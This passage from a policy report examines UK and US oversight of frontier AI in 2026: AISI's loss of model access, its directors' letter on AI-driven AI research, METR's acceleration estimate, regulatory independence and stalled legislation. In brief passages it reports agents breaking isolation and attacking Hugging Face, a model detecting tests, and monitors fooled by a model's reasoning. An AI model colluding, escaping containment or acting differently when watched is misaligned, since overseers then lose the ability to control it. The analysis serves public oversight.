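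It is unclear how many models AISI did not get access to. It certainly had no access to Mythos 5.1, as de Zoete acknowledged. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The reports on OpenAI's two models describe what the White House asked for but are less clear about what OpenAI did.

The reversal, like the request, was quiet. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier President Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, so the administration may have been becoming more open to oversight in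 general. Nobody has publicly explained the change.

The 17-day figure for the interruption matches the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 on 9 September, so the interruption lasted at least 32 days. For a model whose main danger is its skill at hacking, those days matter most because British hospitals and banks could have used them to look for the security holes it would find.

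The American argument has some merit. A government that has just learned a model can break into its own systems has reason to fix them before more people get access, and each extra connection gives a thief another route to the model. But AISI had tested earlier models from both companies without public complaint from Washington, and officials did not say what had made the institute less trustworthy in September.

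Voluntary access turned out to require the consent of both the developer and its home government. The White House was also only making a request, and neither American nor British law obliged Anthropic to submit its model for testing. But Washington had already blocked Anthropic that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, as Bloomberg reported, so the company had good reason to treat the request as more than a request. AISI had nothing comparable to offer or threaten. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction, so a British statute might have left Anthropic with conflicting demands from two governments and an easy decision to follow Washington's.

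The day after the Telegraph's story, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), arguing that several risk-management practices had fallen behind the models and that dangers were now appearing earlier, while developers were still building the models. AISI did not ask for powers. It said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to work with companies on good practice that might later become formal standards. This polite approach was probably wise, since AISI had just lost access for a month.

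### The letter of 29 November 2026

Seven weeks later AISI's directors used their only power by writing to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The four-page letter, from De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the director of research, was about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. The end point of that process would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better versions of themselves without human help. The directors thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months".

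They argue that AI agents are doing more and more of the research that produces new models, which appears to be making development faster. Meanwhile, people can check less of what the agents do, and the automated tools that might replace human checking don't work well enough. If both trends continue, AI systems would do most of the work of making their successors just as humans lost the ability to tell whether that work was safe.

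ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German site's commentary, and Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, set out the letter's main figures. The sources of those figures vary a good deal.

| Claim | Whose evidence |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI researcher directs nearly six working days of agent labour each day, up from half a day early in 2026 | OpenAI's own |
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own |
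| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, a private evaluator, from internal company data |
| Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work at Anthropic, and people read about 50 | Anthropic's internal platform |
| GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs | AISI's tests |
| Asked to check another model's work, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations | AISI's tests |
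| It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning | AISI's tests |

The claims about speed rest on the companies' own data. Investors like to hear that an AI developer has automated its research, but not that it has lost track of its agents, so the monitoring figures deserve more trust than the productivity figures. Anthropic's 26% also depends on its own judgment about who "led" a piece of work, and another company might define that differently.

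The strangest result, in the last row, comes from AISI's own work on supervision. Companies monitor their agents partly by having another model read the agents' reasoning, on the theory that it will reveal any plan to do something wrong. In AISI's test, seeing this reasoning made the monitor much worse, perhaps because it made the violations sound justified. The result covers only one model in one role, but it undercuts the obvious plan of using more AI to watch AI.

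De Zoete and Burnikell wrote "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" before their main conclusion, that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to oversee and control them. They were more definite about current safety techniques, saying that no reliable evidence showed these would be adequate for much more capable systems and that nobody knows how to make sure a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding paper of 2023, had also said that the ability to build powerful systems was running ahead of the ability to make them safe. Three years later, after testing more than 30 models, AISI could describe this gap in far more detail, but the gap had not closed.

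The directors said in their letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way. That may well be true, and it is a reason to prepare early. But the claim is hard to test, because a lack of evidence now doesn't count against it, so readers need to know what would. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, helps by explaining that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that there are reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also discusses what evidence would help governments keep track.

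### What the prime minister did with it

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter on 30 November, the afternoon he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he read out the letter's conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain". His office's announcement that day described a "dangerous tipping point" but left out the uncertainty. By the next morning, Woollacott's headline described AI that "could soon operate without human control".

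He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said Britain would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four points, which *Burnham* (Self, 2026) summarises as follows: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' safety work, and bad actors should not be able to obtain the technology. AISI would publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, and other countries could call on its expertise.

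Very little changed for the companies. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce compulsory testing, though his third point is hard to guarantee without it. AISI's access to the next model still depended on the companies' goodwill.

The letter is the clearest case so far of an expert body changing British AI policy through advice alone. AISI had no vote and could not delay anything, yet the prime minister repeated its conclusion to Parliament within a day and reorganised part of the cabinet system around the subject. The letter does not deserve all the credit, however. The week before, a cyber attack apparently carried out with AI tools had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. More AI-assisted attacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous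 six months combined. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. He had already promised work on AI standards in a speech to the United Nations in September, and the Budget had provided the extra money.

Some of his measures were clearly responses to the attack. He ordered an investigation into it and a review of every department's cyber defences, and the government promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill committing it to consider whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The letter's influence is easiest to see in his remarks about AI that builds AI, because the attack had nothing to do with that. A prime minister who had heard only from the companies might have said similar things, but he could not have cited anyone without a stake in the industry.

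### METR and what a company lets outsiders print

The estimate that models were improving twice as fast comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Because it has no government backing, it relies on whatever access companies agree to give, as AISI does. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, went further inside one company than AISI's published work usually does, using Anthropic's internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks. METR put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and thought AI's help with the research most likely explained most of the increase.

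Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. This reason is plausible, since rivals would want details of how a laboratory speeds up its research, and anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want those details to spread. But the redactions prevent anyone else from checking the estimate by reworking the figures or looking for a simpler explanation. The estimate reached the prime minister as independent evidence, although the independent analysis behind it relied on the company's data.

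METR did manage to tell readers that the missing evidence was the most important part, which is more useful than leaving it out without saying so. In a separate review, it also criticised its host, Anthropic, saying that the company's August report on the risks of its models had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced, in papers for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have helped, but Anthropic didn't mention it in its explanation.

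METR had also investigated OpenAI's July incident, and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The British government therefore relied partly on a foreign charity for two of the most important AI safety findings of 2026.

METR, unlike AISI, can publish a criticism without worrying about a minister's plans for the G20, but AISI can put a finding before a prime minister and, through him, Parliament. METR's estimate reached them because AISI's directors included it in their letter. Neither organisation could have produced the estimate if Anthropic had declined to share its data, and no British or American law would have required the company to explain its refusal.

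## Independence: how well these bodies are protected from ministers and companies

Andy Burnham chose to publish the AISI directors' letter, but he could have kept it private. Officials inside government can say unwelcome things only as long as ministers tolerate it. AISI's staff also need the companies' consent to see new models, so they have to stay on good terms with both ministers and companies.

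Formal independence is the protection a law gives a public body, such as a fixed term for its chair. Actual independence is the freedom its officials have in practice. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) divide actual independence into two parts: officials form their own view of what to do, and they can act on it without outside restriction. Politicians and regulated companies can interfere with either part.

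### Measuring independence

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) contains the best-known measure of formal independence. It scores regulators in 17 West European countries from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence), using officials' answers to questionnaires that asked only about rules written into the regulators' statutes. Five groups of questions count equally toward the score.

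| What Gilardi scored | Answers near 1 | Answers near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Term over eight years, no reappointment, no dismissal, no other government post | No fixed term; a minister appoints and dismisses at will |
| Management board | As for the head | As for the head |
| Relations with government and parliament | The law states the agency's independence; only a court can overturn its decisions | Ministers can overturn any decision |
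| Money and organisation | Fees from regulated firms; the agency controls its own budget and staff | The government pays and decides |
| Powers | The agency alone regulates its field | The agency only gives advice |

Gilardi's index gives its top score for source of funding to regulators paid for by fees from the firms they oversee, because ministers can't cut off that money. The fees might also make the regulators' staff more attentive to the firms' interests, but the index is meant to measure only independence from politicians.

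The 106 regulators averaged 0.41, and the highest scored 0.83. About a fifth scored zero because a ministry regulated directly. Regulators of telecoms and electricity were roughly twice as independent as those for medicines, food safety and the environment.

Gilardi argues that governments make regulators independent so that investors will find their promises easier to believe. Investors in a power network, for example, worry that ministers will promise friendly rules and change them once the money is spent. Governments therefore give up the most control where they want private investment, and less where they want to protect the public. AI safety belongs to the second group, and AISI would score close to zero on Gilardi's scale of independence. The government funds it and picks its leaders, and its only formal power is to advise.

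It is less clear whether legal protection makes regulators independent in practice. Martino Maggetti scored 16 European regulators on their actual independence from politicians, using signs such as how often people moved between the regulator and politics, how partisan its appointments were and how much politicians influenced its budget. Formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their scores. Germany's finance regulator was more independent in practice than in law, while the Dutch telecoms regulator was less so.

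Sixteen is a small sample, though. Gilardi and Maggetti report that each extra point of formal independence went with 0.37 points of actual independence, with a standard error of 0.43, which is consistent with either no relationship or a one-for-one relationship. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used a different measure, based on the appointment of agencies' chief executives, and concluded that formal independence was an important determinant of actual independence. The rule of law and the number of veto players (parties or institutions that must agree before policy can change) also mattered.

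Differences in how statutes are scored probably don't explain the disagreement. Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, faulted earlier indices and built a new one from 175 agencies worldwide, but an early version of their index tracked Gilardi's scores quite closely. It seems more likely that statutes help most where politicians habitually obey them and no single party can rewrite them. Britain meets the first condition better than the second, since a government with a large Commons majority can change most laws.

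Even real independence doesn't guarantee good work. Gilardi and Maggetti describe the UK's former Financial Services Authority as independent on paper and in practice, with more than 2,500 staff, but critics still blamed its light-touch regulation for failing to prevent the financial crisis.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had strong protection on paper. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. According to the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court suspended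 that ruling while it considered the case.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who answers for it to the voters. Officials who use that power must therefore answer to the president, which requires that he be able to remove them. The majority considered the FTC's work plainly executive because the agency makes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to court. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it designed independent agencies. According to Ballotpedia, Justice Sotomayor wrote for the dissenters that the Constitution's text and history and the Court's precedents allow Congress to limit the grounds for removal.

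The Court left some questions open, including about bodies that exercise no executive power. On the same day, it upheld limits on the president's power to remove governors of the Federal Reserve, partly because of a "long tradition" of independent monetary policy, as HR Dive reports. An AI regulator would have no such tradition. If Congress created one with the power to block dangerous models, the president could presumably fire its head at will. An article from the think tank AEI proposes partial substitutes for protected terms, such as more specific statutes, stricter disclosure, and rules that nobody can change for a set period.

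The most visible effect on AI so far came in December 2025, when the FTC cancelled its consent order against the AI company Rytr. By then only two of the FTC's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Inside Privacy describes the decision as the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan.

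The order would probably have been set aside even without the dismissals, though more slowly. The president could choose the chair and fill vacant seats until Republicans had a majority, and the new chair had been one of the two dissenters in 2024. But the dismissals left nobody to put the opposite view on record in 2025. The law firm Weil similarly says the old protection against dismissal may have given commissioners from the party out of power a voice in the agency's actions.

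The ruling would barely change an agency's score on Gilardi's index. Grounds for dismissal are one of six items for an agency's head and one of six for its board. If the items in each group count equally, a change from protected tenure to dismissal at will lowers the total by less than 0.05. Yet a seven-year term gives very little protection to a commissioner whom the president can fire at any time.

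### The Competition and Markets Authority

British ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Marcus Bokkerink, without formally dismissing him. They said in a statement on 22 January 2025 that the business secretary had accepted his resignation (UK Parliament, *The Competition and Markets Authority*, 2025). But the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reported that ministers forced him out because he had not convinced them that the CMA was focused enough on growth. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said in Davos that he had a "different strategic approach" (Alliance News, *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor*, 2025).

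Ministers cannot normally dismiss a British regulator's chair over a disagreement about strategy, but because Bokkerink resigned, they did not have to prove any grounds for dismissal. When he left, he warned that competition authorities must not become "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests" (Retail Week).

In 2025 the UK government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's businesses in Britain and China. The government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) presented his experience in technology as an advantage. The government then issued a "strategic steer" telling the CMA to support economic growth, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. When ministers wanted to make Gurr the permanent chair in February 2026, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee judged him independent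 enough for the job. But he was the only candidate, which they called "not the hallmark of a robust recruitment process", openDemocracy reported. They also wanted "risk mitigation measures" and rigorous use of the CMA's powers over digital markets, according to MLex. The Department for Business and Trade rejected the criticism of the recruitment, and Gurr got the post.

It is hard to tell how the CMA's work on AI has changed. About six weeks after Bokkerink left as chair, the authority ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Officials gave a legal reason, so they may well have reached the same result under him. The harm is that outsiders can no longer be sure of this, and whoever runs the next case involving a large AI company will know why Bokkerink lost his job.

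Gilardi and Maggetti argue that a regulator cannot answer to both ministers and companies, so one controlled by ministers should at least be well protected from industry. That holds when ministers and companies want different things. But in January 2025 ministers were courting investors, and both groups were pressing regulators in the same direction.

### Two renamed institutes and an abolished department

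The British and American AI safety institutes had no statutes of their own to protect them, so ministers could change them without a vote. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and asked it to help guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

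In Britain, testing continued much as before and work on keeping advanced AI under control grew. Bias got less attention, although government test results on it would later have been useful to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The American change went deeper because CAISI's officials, who still tested American models, also had to defend the companies that make them.

Burnham also acted within his powers when he abolished the technology department in July 2026, since a prime minister can rearrange departments without asking Parliament first. Peers raised an urgent question about the future of AI and science policy (Saran 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*), but they could not block the change.

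The reorganisation also made the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a minister in both the Cabinet Office, which houses AISI, and the business department, which promotes the industry. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to him that September from the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, addresses him in both roles. So far AISI's staff don't seem to have softened anything. They published some of their most uncomfortable findings after the move, including the one about their own agents' attacks on real organisations. But the arrangement has so far operated only under a prime minister who wanted to lead the world on AI safety.

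### How companies gain influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that both harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes good laws that companies persuaded ministers to pass, and bad laws that ministers passed without industry influence.

Companies can influence expert bodies without bribery, through information, money, careers or a shared outlook. Officials often know only what a developer tells them, so the developer can stress the helpful facts and hold back the rest. Companies also pay for lobbyists, political donations and university research. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

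Career prospects influence officials less visibly, because an official who hopes to join a company later has a reason not to annoy it now. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the officials vetting the appointment noted that 14 months had passed since he last had access to government information and that he would not advise on specific UK policy, but admitted that it was hard to show that everything he knew was out of date. Company influence is hardest to detect when it comes through a shared outlook. Officials who admire the executives they meet, or have the same training, may come to see the problems as the executives do.

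In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about how companies influence AI policy, with people from government, universities and think tanks, mostly American. They excluded anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed a list of possible routes of influence and asked which mattered. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, information management in nine and the status of technology executives in seven.

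Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation, or none. This differs from the economist George Stigler's classic theory, in which established firms seek strict rules to keep out newcomers. It also differs from the Lords' 2024 warning about safety rules that would shut out small rivals. Companies using AI policy against their competitors came up in only three interviews. The study is a good guide to what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, but it can't show how often the influence worked. The interviewer's list may also have prompted some of the answers.

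*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading or stretching existing law. The usual justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it there is. Journalists write about disputes, so the news articles in the study are not a fair sample of government decisions. Their definition of capture is also much looser than Wei and colleagues'. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking the law, but it has captured a regulator only if someone declines to enforce the law because of its influence.

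Those who distrust regulators also use the idea of capture to argue for fewer of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture need not be corrupt and that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would also have reasons to sway a central AI regulator. The copyright revolt, which the creative industries backed, partly supports this.

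### Matt Clifford and ARIA

The clearest British dispute about careers concerned the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, had chaired it since July 2022. Around the start of September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America, and that he would stay on as ARIA's chair.

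On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan that this was "a clear conflict of interest". Much of ARIA's research involves AI, and its chair can learn commercially valuable information about the projects it funds. She asked what assessment officials had made beforehand, and whether any conflict could be too serious to manage by recusing the chair from certain decisions.

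Anthropic said Clifford's new role would not conflict with his work at ARIA, according to *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026). The technology site The Stack reported Clifford as saying that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for a say. The company's defence has some merit, because ARIA funds research and regulates nobody, so he could not have used the chair to exempt Anthropic from a rule. But his new role would have covered governments outside North America, including the one that funds ARIA, so he would have been that government's appointee while also lobbying it.

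Matt Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair on 7 September, saying that he did not want his new role at Anthropic to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. The business and science secretary asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and he agreed, with safeguards (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

ARIA already had a *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) meant to stop outsiders from compromising the agency's judgement, but the policy leaves each case to the discretion of the people applying it. A public letter from an MP changed the outcome. Rules of this kind also deal mainly with interests people hold while in office. Clifford had to declare his private interests when he was the prime minister's AI adviser, but people cannot declare a job that a company has not yet offered them.

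### Life peers and second jobs

Peers have more secure tenure than any regulator. Because they are members for life, they would score at or near the top on Gilardi's items for length of term, reappointment and dismissal. No minister could have dismissed Baroness Kidron as Trump dismissed Slaughter. A regulator's chair on a fixed term may also want to be reappointed, which is a reason to please the minister as the term runs out. A prime minister can still appoint more peers, and most peers remain loyal to a party, but neither is a threat to an individual peer who causes trouble.

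The same security does not protect peers from companies. Most have no salary, so many have other work. Lord Booth-Smith, who had worked for Sunak in Downing Street, sought official advice before taking a post in external affairs at Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic* considers whether he might carry sensitive information out of government. It notes that more than eleven months had passed, that the government had changed, and that another department had been in charge of AI policy.

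Whether someone should vote on AI bills while an AI company pays him is a separate question. House of Lords rules allow peers to hold such jobs, but peers must register them and must not sell parliamentary influence. Clifford had to give up one of his two posts within days even though he regulated nobody, whereas a peer can keep both a seat and a company job for life.

A compromised chair can steer a whole regulator, but a peer with a stake in AI has only one vote among several hundred, and colleagues who read the register of interests can discount what he says. Life membership protects individual peers from ministers better than fixed terms protect regulators. It does not protect peers from companies, and the safeguard there is mostly public disclosure of their interests.

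### The price of current knowledge

The usual reply to worries about capture is that some closeness to industry is unavoidable. The newest models exist only inside a few companies, which also employ many of the people who understand them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, who "are not disinterested". Wei and colleagues accept that regulators need industry's technical knowledge. One of their interviewees, a former congressional staffer, recalled witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who mixed useful information with points that suited their employer.

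AISI's record partly supports the case for hiring from industry. Its scientific leaders came partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it has still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Former insiders know which tests to run and which of a company's excuses to disbelieve. A government that refused to hire them would get weaker tests and depend even more on what developers chose to report.

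This argument justifies recruiting researchers from the companies and seeing models before release, but not chairing a public agency while working for one of the companies, because Clifford already knew the field before Anthropic hired him. It also doesn't remove the temptation of a later job in the industry. That temptation is probably the greatest threat to AISI's independence, since its researchers' skills are worth most to the firms whose models they test. A waiting period before they could join those firms would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off some good candidates who can already earn far more elsewhere.

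## How much checking elected bodies do by comparison

Peers, regulators and AISI's researchers have made many marginal changes to AI policy. Whether that makes them the main check depends on what elected politicians proposed and changed in the same years, how fast they did it, and whether the changes lasted.

### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters said companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules. But Congress had not written national rules to replace the state laws, so the ban would have left most AI companies with very few AI-specific rules.

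Republican senators tied the ban to federal broadband money, and two of them, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, then agreed on a five-year version. Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, abandoned the deal almost at once and moved to delete the whole clause. The Senate deleted it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other senators who had wanted a ban voted for deletion once the ban was clearly going to fail.

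The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill two days later. The Senate had to vote only once, while Britain's unelected House of Lords had defeated the government five times that year and still lost every disputed clause. American senators are elected, and the House cannot pass a law without the Senate's agreement.

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published a letter to the leaders of both parties opposing any "sweeping moratorium" on state laws, and Congress passed the bill without one. On 11 December President Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI rules. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge the rules in court and officials to use federal funding as leverage.

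The next proposal was much more limited. In June 2026 a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, published a draft House bill that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It covered only laws "targeting the development of AI models", and in exchange large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week, while its chief executive was meeting congressional leaders.

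The Senate's vote held, and it seems to have made a ban harder to get. Congress has been much worse at passing AI laws of its own. In July members of both parties turned part of the draft into a separate bill on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By December Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

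### The state laws that survived

California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws after the Senate left states free to do so. California's legislature had already passed one frontier AI bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, included many of these recommendations in its successor, SB 53. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes.

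| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who carries the main duties | Developers with more than $500m in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations | Broadly the same companies |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
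| Who enforces it | The attorney general; the emergency services office receives the reports | The attorney general; a new office in the financial regulator oversees developers |
| Largest penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

California also requires developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally before release. In late 2026, British MPs and European lawyers were still arguing about the gap in oversight of such use. California can enforce its law because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

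The duties are still light. A company that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it has complied, and a $1 million fine is very little to a developer worth hundreds of billions. Neither state can order a company to hold back a model. New York's legislators had wanted to prohibit the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's changes removed that prohibition. Most of California's definitions of a reportable incident require a death or an injury. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, so probably only a narrower clause, about models that deceive their own developer, would have required the company to report the break-in.

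California enacted an AI law a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill. The British government promised an AI law in July 2024 but had not introduced a bill by December 2026.

### A bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Evidence published by the UK Parliament in late 2025 mentions rumours that ministers had put off the consultation until the new year. It also quotes the government as saying the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would have left out ChatGPT.

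MPs could do little about the delay, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable. An independent MP, Iqbal Mohamed, opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025, but it was held in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where MPs cannot vote on the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ministers can move quickly when they want to. By May 2026, four months after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, they had taken powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act.

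At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said this overstated English law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without a licence, but the developer is unlikely to be committing a crime. Narayan's argument was also odd for this government, which had set out in December 2024 to relax the copyright law he was relying on.

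### The hearing of 13 October

MPs have pressed hardest through select committees. On 22 September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing and whether they would accept a duty to report signs that human control was failing.

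The committee heard three panels in one afternoon. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving. Kokotajlo and Adler had worked at OpenAI, and Irving had been AISI's chief scientist. One former OpenAI researcher said that companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). This order let MPs put the former employees' evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, then question AISI's director and two senior officials.

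Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the unelected House of Lords, answered elected MPs' questions on behalf of the AI company Anthropic, according to the witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

The chair, Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, criticised his own party's government afterwards, saying officials had admitted that it "has still not decided how or when it will act". The committee opened a long-term inquiry and said it would return to unanswered questions and track ministers' promises (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It published its first report, which called for new laws, five weeks after the hearing.

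That was quick, but the hearing did not lead to the one AI clause the government brought forward that month, because Narayan had announced his plans for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill the day before MPs heard the evidence.

### The prime minister on 30 November

Fifteen committee chairs questioned Andy Burnham on 30 November, and the transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) has 71 questions. Burnham said in his first answer that he had "something significant to say about AI", before anyone had asked about it. Answering Byrne, he then read from the AISI letter and set out his four principles. The MPs gave him a public occasion to speak, but most of the content came from AISI's directors and his own recent conversations.

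Byrne's second question was whether the companies would accept the prime minister's principles, given that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading developers and that some of them thought "intervention is needed", but he did not say that any company had agreed to anything.

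Byrne had also asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company refused. On 4 December he asked instead for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that publishing the material could help rival developers, but said that showing it to a committee in confidence was different (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). A Commons committee can formally demand documents, but the House has not fined anyone for refusing since 1666. The obstacle for both AISI and elected MPs was therefore that a company held the evidence and decided who saw it.

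Publicity works better when a company or its staff have something to lose. Matt Clifford resigned from ARIA three days after Dame Chi Onwurah's open letter about his two jobs. None of the regulators' cases described earlier ended as quickly.
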